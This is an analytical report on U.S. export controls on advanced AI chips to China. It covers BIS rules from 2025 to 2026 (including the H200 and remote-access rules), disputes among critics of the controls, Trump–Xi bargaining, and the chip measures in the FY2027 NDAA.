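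Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, criticizes how the controls have grown. Jake Sullivan had promised a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a few critical technologies and open trade in the rest. Triolo argues that the yard was too big from the start. The October 2022 rules treated chips made at 16 or 14 nanometres as advanced, when leading companies were already producing at 7 and 5. (A smaller number means a newer manufacturing process.) He says the government did no cost-benefit analysis of those rules. He also argues that the limits on equipment turned each restricted Chinese factory into an incubator for Chinese toolmakers, which now compete with American ones abroad.

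The controls also harm allies. China accounted for 29 percent of sales in 2023 at the Dutch toolmaker ASML, which ICLE cites as a reason the Dutch are reluctant to add restrictions. In a mid-2025 commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Elly Rostoum warned that blanket bans and rules that apply to companies abroad can "undermine trust, fracture alliances, and push neutral countries toward alternative systems". She and Triolo both blame the controls for China's restrictions on rare earths. Triolo thinks Beijing is unlikely ever to license rare earths for use by the American military, whose missile guidance systems all contain rare earth magnets.

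None of these authors would abolish the controls. They welcome some of what Trump has allowed, but they want a general rule instead of his individual deals. ITIF complained in December 2025 that the administration had not decided what it wanted to protect, yet demanded "a cut of the revenue for anything that goes over the fence".

| Author | Would free | Would still control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ITIF | AI chips for most Chinese buyers, 6 or 12 months after release | All chips for organisations that threaten U.S. security; the most advanced chipmaking equipment |
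| Triolo | Older AI chips such as the H200; memory chips and the equipment to make them | AI chips of Nvidia's newest designs; equipment for processors at 3 or 2 nanometres |
| CEPA (Rostoum) | Chips now under broad bans | Military uses, through licensing shared with allies |

They disagree most about equipment. ITIF wants to keep the joint controls with Japan and the Netherlands, above all on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. "It's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish," it says. It accepts that these controls cost toolmakers money and hopes they can sell more in friendly countries. Triolo calls access to the Chinese market "imperative" for American toolmakers and would lift controls on much of what they sell. Thompson would drop the controls on finished chips and tighten those on equipment, so on machines he is closer to Amodei than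 to Triolo. These positions don't fit on a single scale from strict to loose, since a government could loosen one kind of control and tighten the other.

Opponents of a small yard doubt that anyone can sell to China's civilians without also supplying its military. Girishankar and Borman point to Beijing's declared policy of quickly turning commercial advances into military ones. The H200 licences show the difficulty. The Associated Press reported that the Pentagon has identified some of the approved buyers as having ties to the Chinese military.

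ITIF proposes banning all sales to listed military companies and drawing up a new list if the existing ones miss some. This would stop direct sales, but a military laboratory could still rent computing power from an unlisted civilian company. Triolo questions the threat itself, arguing that every country's military borrows from civilian technology and that the Pentagon's definition of a military company has stretched to include consumer businesses such as Alibaba and the carmaker BYD. He adds that there is no evidence that any military has gained a decisive new capability from generative AI. That is a fair objection to claims about present harm, but a weaker one to Amodei's position, since he wants to deny China a capability before it exists.

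### Four questions that divide them

Huang sells the chips, Amodei's company competes with Chinese AI developers, and Triolo works for a consultancy with a China practice, so who holds a view is a poor guide to whether it is right. Their disagreements come down to four questions that evidence can help settle.

The case for selling chips to China depends on looser controls lasting, because Chinese developers have little reason to build on American chips if Washington may cut off the supply again. ITIF says American chipmakers already have "no predictable policy to plan against". Either government can end the trade. Lawfare describes a struggle between Congress and the president over who controls export policy, while China has "simultaneously approved and throttled imports" of the same chips. People who want tighter controls hope Congress will win, whereas ITIF wants Congress and the president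 to agree on a lasting and more open policy.

*What do the controls cost?* All three camps accept that American companies lose sales. Girishankar and Borman say the test is whether those companies lose ground to foreign rivals, which allied controls can prevent. Triolo expects the controls to "cripple" toolmakers, but ICLE cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found in 2024 that customers elsewhere had replaced the lost Chinese business within a few quarters. Views differ even within one think tank, CSIS, whose paper *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers* argues that a bill to add further restrictions would hurt the industry without making the country safer.

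Huang's case for selling chips to China depends on whether loosening the controls would reverse its move to domestic chips, while Amodei's case for the controls depends mainly on whether they slow China. The controls may hold back Chinese AI today and still speed up the Chinese chip industry, since they give Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Even if the controls caused the move to domestic chips, lifting them might not undo it. Once a Chinese company has paid to switch, it has less reason to switch back, and Beijing may not let it.

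If the United States can cut the costs without loosening the controls, people who favour strict controls could meet many of their critics' complaints and give up little. Girishankar and Borman want the government to coordinate more closely with allies, so that foreign companies do not take the sales that American ones lose, and to give BIS more staff and expertise. Triolo proposes a standing panel of technical experts, which need not loosen anything, and regular reviews of the thresholds, which would raise them as technology advances. Subsidies for American chipmaking would leave the controls as they are, but Macchiavelli doubts that they would help, because the money may go to companies, such as Intel, that are already far behind the leaders.

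## What the administration loosened, kept and tightened in 2025 and 2026

In its first 22 months, the second Trump administration eased one long-standing control on AI chips for China, imposed several new controls and gave some of them up in negotiations, and then restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries. By September 2025, the Congressional Research Service was saying that the policy had "both tightened and loosened" the rules. Much of what looked like loosening in 2025 only removed restrictions that the same administration had added a few weeks or months earlier.

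| Date | Act | Instrument | Direction | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | 42 Chinese additions to the Entity List | Rule | Tighter | In force |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 | Notice to the company | Tighter | In force, but BIS began approving sales in August 2025 |
| May 2025 | Non-enforcement of the AI Diffusion Rule | Announcement | Looser, mainly outside China | BIS formally removed most of the rule in November 2026 |
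| May 2025 | Licence requirement for chip-design software | Notices to companies | Tighter | Ended in July 2025 |
| August 2025 | Approval of H20 and AMD MI308 sales for 15 percent of the proceeds | Individual licences | Looser than in April | Unclear, since licence details are confidential |
| September 2025 | 23 more Chinese additions to the Entity List | Rule | Tighter | In force |
| September 2025 | End of a standing permission for Samsung and SK Hynix factories in China | Rule | Tighter | Effective from December 31, 2025 |
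| September 30, 2025 | Affiliates rule | Interim final rule | Tighter | On hold from November 10, 2025 to January 10, 2027 |
| January 15, 2026 | H200 rule | Rule on licensing policy | Looser | In force |
| January 15, 2026 | 25 percent tariff on H200-class imports | Presidential proclamation | Adds a cost to licensed sales | In force |
| November 19, 2026 | Remote-access rule | Interim final rule | Tighter | In force; existing data centres have until February 17, 2027 |

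The administration loosened restrictions through licences, licensing policy and suspensions, but left the underlying China controls in place. None of these actions raised the performance thresholds in entry 3A090, took Huawei or SMIC off the Entity List, or eased the controls on chipmaking machines.

### Restrictions imposed and then traded away

BIS spent much of 2025 adding restrictions. It added 42 names to the Entity List in March, and in May it warned that Huawei had developed its Ascend AI chips in breach of U.S. controls and that anyone who used them would break the rules too. In September it added 23 more names, including companies that had allegedly supplied SMIC with controlled equipment. It also withdrew a permission that month that had let the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix bring American equipment into their Chinese factories without a separate licence each time.

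Until April 2025 Nvidia could ship its H20 chip to China without a licence. BIS then required one, and in August it approved sales of the H20 and of AMD's MI308 chip on condition that the government received 15 percent of the proceeds. This was a concession compared with April, but it left Nvidia worse off than on January 20, 2025, because the company now needed a licence and had to give up part of its revenue.

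The curbs on chip-design software, which engineers use to lay out and check a chip's circuits, lasted five to six weeks, from late May to early July 2025. BIS told the suppliers, many of them American, that they needed licences for sales to China. It withdrew the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American companies. Both governments were undoing recent restrictions, so on paper nothing had changed since early spring. But Washington had previously refused to bargain over export controls, and the Congressional Research Service reports that some former officials saw the new deals as a break with that practice. It also cites reports that BIS held back other measures against China during the tariff talks.

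The affiliates rule was the largest restriction that the administration gave up in 2025. The Entity List had covered only the companies named on it, so a listed company could buy through a subsidiary that BIS had not named. The new rule extended the licence requirements to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed companies. This would close the subsidiary route, but it would not cover a business that a listed company has sold. Huawei, for example, sold its phone business Honor to a Chinese government consortium in 2020, and BIS never listed Honor.

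BIS published the affiliates rule on September 30, 2025 and suspended it for a year on November 10, as part of the truce that Trump and Xi reached at the end of October. In exchange, China suspended for a year the rare earth licensing rules it had announced on October 9. It also suspended a ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and agreed to buy American farm goods. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026), by September 2026 China was meeting its soybean target but lagging on a pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm products, and American officials said that rare earth deliveries were falling short.

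It extended the suspension anyway. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end date from November 9, 2026 to January 10, 2027. China matched the extension by suspending its own export controls on 16 American companies and organisations for two more months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). BIS has not repealed the affiliates rule, and it is keeping the public comments on it for later rulemaking. If nobody acts by January 10, the rule will apply again, so American negotiators can use its return as a threat.

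### How the H200 rule works

The H200 rule differs from these reversals because it loosened a control Trump had inherited. Until January 15, 2026, BIS judged applications to send such chips to China under a presumption of denial. It now reviews them case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The new TPP limit is more than four times the main control threshold, a TPP of 4,800. The H200 is at roughly three quarters of each limit, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B300 has a TPP of at least 36,000 and remains under the presumption of denial.

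The easier policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial for shipments from other countries and for shipments to Chinese-owned companies outside China. A Chinese company can therefore get case-by-case review for H200s going to its data centre in Beijing, but not for H200s going to its data centre in Malaysia.

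To qualify, the exporter has to submit a set of certifications with supporting evidence:

| Subject | What the exporter must show or promise |
| --- | --- |
| Supply | The exports will not delay any American order for the exporter's advanced chips, or take factory capacity away from chips for American users |
| Volume | Exports of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50 percent of shipments to customers in the United States |
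| Use | No military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological use, and no remote access for barred users |
| Buyer | A description of how the buyer screens its own customers and physically secures the site |
| Rented computing | A list of remote users linked to China, Russia and six other places, and a promise not to pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users |
| Testing | An independent American laboratory will confirm the chips' specifications before each shipment leaves the United States |

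The volume cap limits exports to China to half of a chip's American sales, counted from its first American shipment to the date of the application. If American customers had received a million H200s by then, Nvidia could send up to 500,000 to China. The allowance grows with every domestic sale and never resets, so it is largest for a chip that has been on sale for years. A chip sold only in China would have an allowance of zero. BIS also limited the policy to chips that were already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. Together these conditions stop Nvidia from designing a chip for China to qualify under this policy, as it designed the H20 to score just below the 2023 thresholds.

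The testing laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale. It can test a sample from each batch instead of every chip. Testing in the United States works well for checking that the chips are no faster than the licence allows, but it cannot show who will use them. BIS depends largely on what the Chinese buyer tells the exporter about that. It can verify the answers with "any methods it deems appropriate", although the Congressional Research Service notes that BIS has had difficulty inspecting licensed users in China. The conditions are therefore better at controlling the chips themselves and protecting American supply than at preventing military use, which is the main reason for the controls.

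Some of the terms were also hard to meet. Pillsbury's *Trump Administration Takes Several Trade Actions Targeting Advanced AI Semiconductors* (2026) called the requirements "onerous" and reported that John Molenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, had warned the Commerce Department that a global shortage of memory chips could make the supply condition difficult to satisfy. BIS expected only about 100 more licence applications a year. It granted H200 licences in May 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), and Nvidia said they attracted little interest at first.

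### The government's 15 and 25 percent

The August 2025 arrangement tied the 15 percent payment directly to a licence. If the payment is a tax, it conflicts with the constitutional ban on export taxes. That ban does not cover user fees, which are charges for a service the government provides, but ECRA bars BIS from charging for a licence.

The government could reply that the payment is neither, because the companies agreed to it. This is a weak answer, since they agreed in order to get licences that BIS had the power to withhold. But the objection may never reach a judge, because Nvidia and AMD have the clearest standing to sue and could lose the sales if they won. Congress could also ban such arrangements, an option the Congressional Research Service set out in 2025.

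The administration collects its 25 percent on the H200 differently, through an import tariff. In January 2026, Trump put a 25 percent tariff on a very narrow group of chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Factories outside the United States, chiefly in Taiwan, make almost all of these chips. The H200 rule covers only exports from the United States, so a chip bound for China has to enter the United States first. The importer pays the tariff on entry, the laboratory tests the chips, and the exporter then ships them to China. Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export goods, but Trump's tariff proclamation doesn't allow it for these chips.

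The tariff's two bands closely match the licensed chips. One covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second, which includes the H200 at 15,832 and about 4,800. The other covers a TPP from 20,800 to 21,100 and includes AMD's MI325X, the other chip that BIS gave as an example in its rule. The tariff would not apply to an H20, which has a TPP of 2,368. Trump also exempted chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, consumer products, industry and government, which leaves few uses other than export. Pillsbury concluded that in practice the tariff seems to apply to chips on their way to China.

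This makes the 25 percent charge easier to defend than the 15 percent one. It is formally a tax on imports, which the Constitution allows, and BIS does not charge it for issuing a licence. A challenger could still argue that a tariff with exemptions for nearly every domestic use is in effect an export tax. Importers may also be able to avoid the tariff. American customs law lets them bring in some goods duty-free for testing if they post a bond and re-export the goods within a set time, and Pillsbury thought this option might be available.

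Neither payment makes the sales safer, because neither changes what a military laboratory can do with the chips. Supporters can say that the Treasury now gets something from trade that would otherwise benefit only the companies and their customers, but that revenue also gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales.

### The remote-access rule

Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad while the administration was deciding which ones they could buy. BIS advised in 2009 that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia's newest chips and rent them to a Chinese AI company that could not legally buy them.

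On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted remote access to advanced chips in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the sender knows that the centre will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. It does not declare that renting chips is an export. A data centre that already has the chips must also get a licence if it later begins to serve such companies above the limit, even if it had no part in the original export.

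The limit is a total TPP of 12,000,000. In terms of the H200, this is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

A data centre can rent about 760 H200s to Chinese companies before it needs a licence. For the B300, which has a higher performance score of 54,000, the limit is about 222 chips. These are small installations for AI companies, which train their largest models on many thousands of chips. BIS adds up the chips in data centres that share resources and work as one system, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting them among buildings. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which pick videos or products for users. This is a major exception for Chinese shopping and social media companies.

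A second part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS also made it harder for chip factories to assume that an outside designer's advanced chip is not a restricted AI chip, which closes some of the ways Chinese designers could have chips made abroad.

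BIS formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule in the same document. It removed the worldwide licence requirement, several licence exceptions and the control on model weights, the numbers that make up a finished AI model. According to Morrison Foerster, it kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and a licence exception for companies that manufacture with them. The removal changed little in practice because BIS had never enforced the rule, but it ended 18 months of uncertainty among exporters about which parts still applied. The administration has replaced a system that sorted the whole world into tiers with a narrower one that singles out five countries and any data centre with large Chinese customers, but addresses the same gap in the controls.

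The rule's effect depends on enforcement and licensing. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", which could cut off their supply of new chips but would not bar them from using the ones they have. BIS will judge applications case by case. A Japanese data centre could therefore get an open review of its application to rent a thousand B300s to a Chinese company, although that company's own subsidiary in Japan would face a presumption of denial if it applied to buy B300s. Morrison Foerster says BIS also made "contestable assertions" about whether earlier rentals were legal, so lawsuits or a revision after the comment period could narrow the rule.

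The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. (The administration now officially calls AI "super intelligence".) That wording suggests that the Commerce Department wanted people to know whose idea the rule was. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations is quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive resigned over the Megaspeed affair, with the new Congress expected to investigate chip smuggling.

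### What Trump and Xi agreed about chips

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on November 19. None of the meetings produced a published agreement on chips.

China's list of results from September, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a board to manage trade, tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. It also includes an extension of the earlier truce, which kept the affiliates rule on hold, but it does not mention chip exports. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, described the extra two months as "more time to see what we can do" on economic matters. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the questions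 the leaders left unresolved.

The remote-access rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The meeting was still friendly. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem as long as they were both in charge, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But the meeting led to no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

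China could retaliate or appeal to Trump directly. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the dispute over the new rule continued, and its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to expire in late November. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) that officials in Beijing blame the new curbs on divisions inside the administration, which gives them a reason to stay close to Trump. His first-term reprieves for ZTE and Huawei both followed personal appeals from Xi. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, a few weeks before the truce expires on January 10.

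### How the forecasts did

As some predicted, the administration has not repealed the controls. BIS still requires licences to send advanced AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment to China.

The prediction that the administration would not narrow the controls it inherited failed on January 15, 2026, when the H200 rule eased a policy that was in place when Trump took office. BIS granted licences under the rule. Early H200 sales in China were small, bringing in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roll Call. The H20 approvals, the end of the software curbs and the suspension of the affiliates rule are better known, but they do not refute the prediction because they undid restrictions that Trump's own administration had introduced. Steinfeld's claim that rescinding controls "in any way" was a political dead end was too strong if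 it covered licensing policy, though he probably did not have that in mind.

Jake Sullivan's forecast about the AI Diffusion Rule also failed. He had said he would be surprised if the Trump administration decided that nothing of the sort was needed. According to Bureau of Industry and Security guidance, companies would have had to start complying on May 15, 2025, 120 days after publication. Shortly before that date, the administration announced that it would drop the rule, and it took another 18 months to decide that something similar was needed.

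The forecast that the administration would keep tightening is harder to score. It fails if more than 14 months passed without a new rule that widened the China controls. BIS published the affiliates rule on September 30, 2025 and the remote-access rule on November 19, 2026, a gap of 13 months and 20 days. The forecast therefore holds by less than two weeks, and only if the affiliates rule counts, though it applied for just six weeks. Without that rule, the last additions to the Entity List came at least 14 months before the remote-access rule. Either way, Gertz's "steady ramp up" is a poor description of a year in which the main changes were a suspension and an easier licensing policy.

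The forecast also fails if the loosening outweighs the new restrictions. It clearly did from November 2025 to November 2026, but the balance has probably shifted toward restriction since then, because the remote-access rule affects Nvidia's newest chips while the H200 rule frees only older ones. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote in *No Red Flags* on December 4 that "the status quo is not coming back". In September, Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, had called Trump the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls", while a White House spokesman claimed "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". Schumer is right about the bargaining but leaves out the restrictions that survived it, and the White House claim is hard to reconcile with the H200 rule.

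The administration's record is a reason for caution about whether its latest tightening will last. BIS began licensing the H20 about four months after restricting it, and dropped the software curbs and suspended the affiliates rule within six weeks of imposing each. In two of the three cases, China had offered relief on rare earths. The Entity List additions, which were not part of these exchanges, have lasted longer. The remote-access rule looks more like the measures Trump traded away, because it is broad, damaging to Beijing, and new just as a truce is about to expire. Its backers at the Treasury and the National Security Council are more powerful than BIS, but Trump can overrule them too.

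## How Congress limits the president's room to loosen

Trump cannot overrule a statute the way he can overrule his own departments. On December 8, 2026, a senior House Republican released the final text of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, which includes three measures on chip exports. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week. Neither chamber had voted on the text by December 9.

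BIS can drop its presumption of denial for sales of Nvidia's best chips to China by publishing a new rule. If Congress passed a law saying that BIS "shall deny" applications for those sales, only another law could allow them.

### The measure that failed in 2025

A year earlier, Congress came close to passing a milder restriction. In September 2025 Senators Banks and Warren proposed the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the defence bill for fiscal 2026. *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (Congressional Record, 2025) would have given American customers first claim on any advanced chip that a company wanted to sell to China.

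The seller would have had to announce the planned sale, with its price and quantity, and give American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for some or all of the chips on the same terms. In its licence application, the seller would then have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders for that chip or a comparable one, that it could not foresee the sale causing one, and that foreign buyers were not getting better terms. BIS would have had to refuse any application without the certification, and the text included no presidential waiver.

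This would have given American buyers priority without banning exports. If no American buyer wanted the chips, the application would have gone to BIS's normal review. The amendment also said that the United States should deny licences for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, but only as a "sense of Congress", which has no legal force. Still, the priority rule could have stopped most sales as long as American demand exceeded supply. It would have covered the H20, because the definition included any data-centre chip with memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more, and the H20 has about 4,000.

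The Senate passed a defence bill that included the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia then led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, to remove the measure, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The final bill left it out. Part of the Act survived in the H200 rule, which requires exporters to show that sales to China will not delay American orders, but BIS can remove that condition at any time.

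### What the AI Overwatch Act would fix in law

The AI Overwatch Act, the first of the three measures in the 2026 bill, contains an outright ban. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in the House. Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Banks and Warren, introduced a Senate version on April 30, 2026. Negotiators have since changed at least the length of the ban, but the April version, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), sets out how the ban would work.

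Under the April text, BIS could not license the fastest chips, called "restricted" chips, for China at all. A chip is restricted if it has a TPP of 21,000 or more, the threshold BIS set in January, or if it has a performance density of 21 or more and a TPP of at least 1,600. A chip is also restricted if it first went on sale after January 1, 2026 and meets the October 2023 thresholds. Slower chips are "covered", and BIS could license them only after giving Congress 30 days' notice, or 60 days in the summer.

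| Chip | BIS policy in early December 2026 | Under the April Senate text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | Licence required; BIS began approving sales in August 2025 | Licence possible after notice to Congress |
| H200 | Case-by-case review | Licence possible after notice to Congress |
| B300, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation | Presumption of denial | BIS must refuse |
| Data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more that first went on sale after the January rule | Presumption of denial, even below 21,000, because the rule eased the policy only for chips already on sale | BIS must refuse |

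The same treatment applies to buyers in Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and to companies anywhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of the five countries. The secretary of state can add other countries under American arms embargoes but cannot take China off the list. BIS could not avoid the ban by redefining TPP, because the text uses the formula as it stood on January 1, 2026.

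The ban has no waiver. Khawam (2026) notes in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that the Arms Export Control Act, the weapons sales law from which the bill borrows its notice procedure, does let the president skip congressional review in an emergency. Khawam finds the lack of a waiver defensible because it is hard to think of an emergency that would require sending advanced AI chips to China, Russia or Iran.

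The ban may have no fixed end date. *Tech* (2026), a news item reposted in July by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that negotiators had cut the ban from two years to 18 months. But the April text gives the ban no end date. It stops BIS from changing the thresholds until 24 months after the administration sends Congress a strategy for winning the AI race, which is probably what "two years" refers to. If the shorter version works the same way, the ban would remain in place, but BIS could start raising the thresholds 18 months after the administration sends the strategy.

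The six-month difference could matter a great deal to Trump. If the ban's length were counted from when he signed the bill at the end of December 2026, a two-year ban would leave him about three weeks of his term in which to loosen it, and an 18-month ban would leave him more than six months. Counting from the strategy would leave him less time in both cases.

### Whether H200 sales survive

Under the April text, H200 sales to China would stop when the bill became law but could later resume. Existing licences for covered chips would end that day. Until two weeks after the administration submitted its strategy, BIS would have to refuse every new application within one business day. The text sets no deadline for the strategy, so the administration could keep the pause short by submitting it quickly.

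After that, BIS would have to send Congress each proposed licence, with the quantity, the buyer and the conditions. It would also have to certify that the sale would not hurt American supply, the American lead in installed computing power, or national security. The hardest certification would be that the government has no information indicating that the buyer supports China's military, intelligence or surveillance capabilities, even indirectly. The Defense Department already identifies Tencent, one of the ten approved H200 buyers, as a "Chinese Military Company", so BIS would find it difficult to certify Tencent truthfully.

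If BIS does certify such buyers, the January rule would allow exports of nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips by Khawam's estimate, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

The bill's supporters play down how much it would change. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, says the bill would codify Trump's own prohibition on exports of Blackwell-class chips, and the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) says it codifies the controls in the H200 rule. They are right about the 21,000 line, but unlike the bill, the H200 rule lets BIS approve a faster chip in an exceptional case and does not cancel any licences.

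The definitions also leave two gaps. A new chip built like the H20 could still avoid the ban, although Khawam says that companies could not design future chips around it. With a TPP just under 2,400 and a large enough die, such a chip would not meet any threshold for new restricted chips. Its fast memory would only make it "covered", so BIS could license it after notifying Congress. The bill also exempts chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, however fast they are. BIS controls the fastest of those chips today, but the bill would not require it to continue.

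### The Chip Security and Match Acts

The other two measures do less to limit what the president can license. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act with bipartisan support. The bill would require location tracking on advanced chips and, according to Roll Call, would make exporters notify the government if someone diverted a chip or tampered with it. This would make smuggling harder to hide, but it would not restrict sales that BIS had approved.

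The Match Act would require the Commerce and State Departments to press allied countries to stop their companies from supplying chipmaking equipment to chip factories in China and other adversary countries. If an ally did not act, the United States would apply its own controls to that ally's companies. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, introduced the bill with fellow Republican Jim Risch and the Democrats Schumer and Andy Kim. The Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML.

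Negotiators softened the Match Act before it reached the final text. Chris McGuire, who served on Biden's National Security Council, told Shepardson and Freifeld that it would still require a ban on using American technology in several critical tools that companies may now export to China. This would limit Trump in an area where he has not yet loosened any controls. McGuire also said that the defence bill would order the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access to AI chips. BIS issued such a requirement in November, so the bill would prevent a later reversal, but the department could still grant the licences.

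### How the measures reached the final bill

Mast's committee passed the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 and a version of the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 in March. By mid-July senators had put all three measures into the manager's amendment, a package of changes that a bill's leaders agree to add together.

The votes on the defence bill itself were much closer, but they are little evidence of lawmakers' views on chip controls. Lee reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026) that the House passed its version by 216 to 212 on July 22, with Democrats opposed mainly because of Trump's war in Iran. Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version the week before for the same reason. In September, Democrats including Schumer and Warren were demanding votes on chip measures stuck in that bill.

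Industry lobbied hard against the Chip Security Act. In September the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led a letter asking congressional leaders to keep the act out of the NDAA, arguing that foreign customers would lose trust in American products if Washington seemed to control them. Anthropic was the notable exception among the large AI companies. Beijing also objected, and *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that a spokesman for its Washington embassy warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains.

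Shortly before the January committee vote, about a dozen conservative influencers posted similar attacks on the AI Overwatch Act within two days, and two of the posts contained the same typo. Mast accused Nvidia of paying for the campaign. Khawam reports that several of the accounts had ties to a public relations firm, but nobody has established who paid, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection.

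The White House has been more reserved than it was in 2025. As of mid-July, the administration had taken no public position on the three bills, although David Sacks had replied "Correct" to a social media post calling the AI Overwatch Act an assault on presidential authority. A veto would also block far more than the chip measures, because the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) authorises the year's military programmes and also covers the State Department, the intelligence agencies, water projects and forests.

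### The Megaspeed case and the Huang hearing

The Business Times credits criticism of Jensen Huang with getting the package through. Much of what lawmakers heard about Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, remains unproven. A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed helped divert sensitive AI technology to China, and the company has denied wrongdoing. American officials also allege that the former Megaspeed executive with whom Huang had an affair has ties to Chinese intelligence, which China denies.

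Huang has admitted the relationship but denies sharing sensitive information. In his opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, he also denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold chips to companies that diverted them to China (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

Senators of both parties were hostile to Jensen Huang. Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* that Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, suggested his mistakes came from arrogance rather than naivety, and that Ricketts wanted to subpoena Nvidia's board. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he did not appear voluntarily on December 17. Huang disclosed that Trump had called him twice while Huang was briefly away from the company.

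The recorded votes cannot show whether the scandal or the testimony changed any votes, because the committees voted months before the scandal and neither chamber had yet voted on the final text. Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, made the most important decision when he approved the three bills, which allowed negotiators to put them in the NDAA. He did so before he opened the hearing, so the testimony cannot explain his decision. The November revelations may have influenced him, but the measures already had broad support in July.

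The scandal probably did more to weaken the opposition than to create a majority. In 2025 a few negotiators could remove the GAIN AI Act at Nvidia's urging without a recorded vote on the issue. Doing the same in the week after the hearing would have been much harder to defend.

### The midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms and take control in January. The outgoing Congress will decide on this year's NDAA, so the election will affect the chip measures mainly if they fail this year. The new majority could then bring them back, but would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Democratic chairs could also continue the investigations and issue their own subpoenas.

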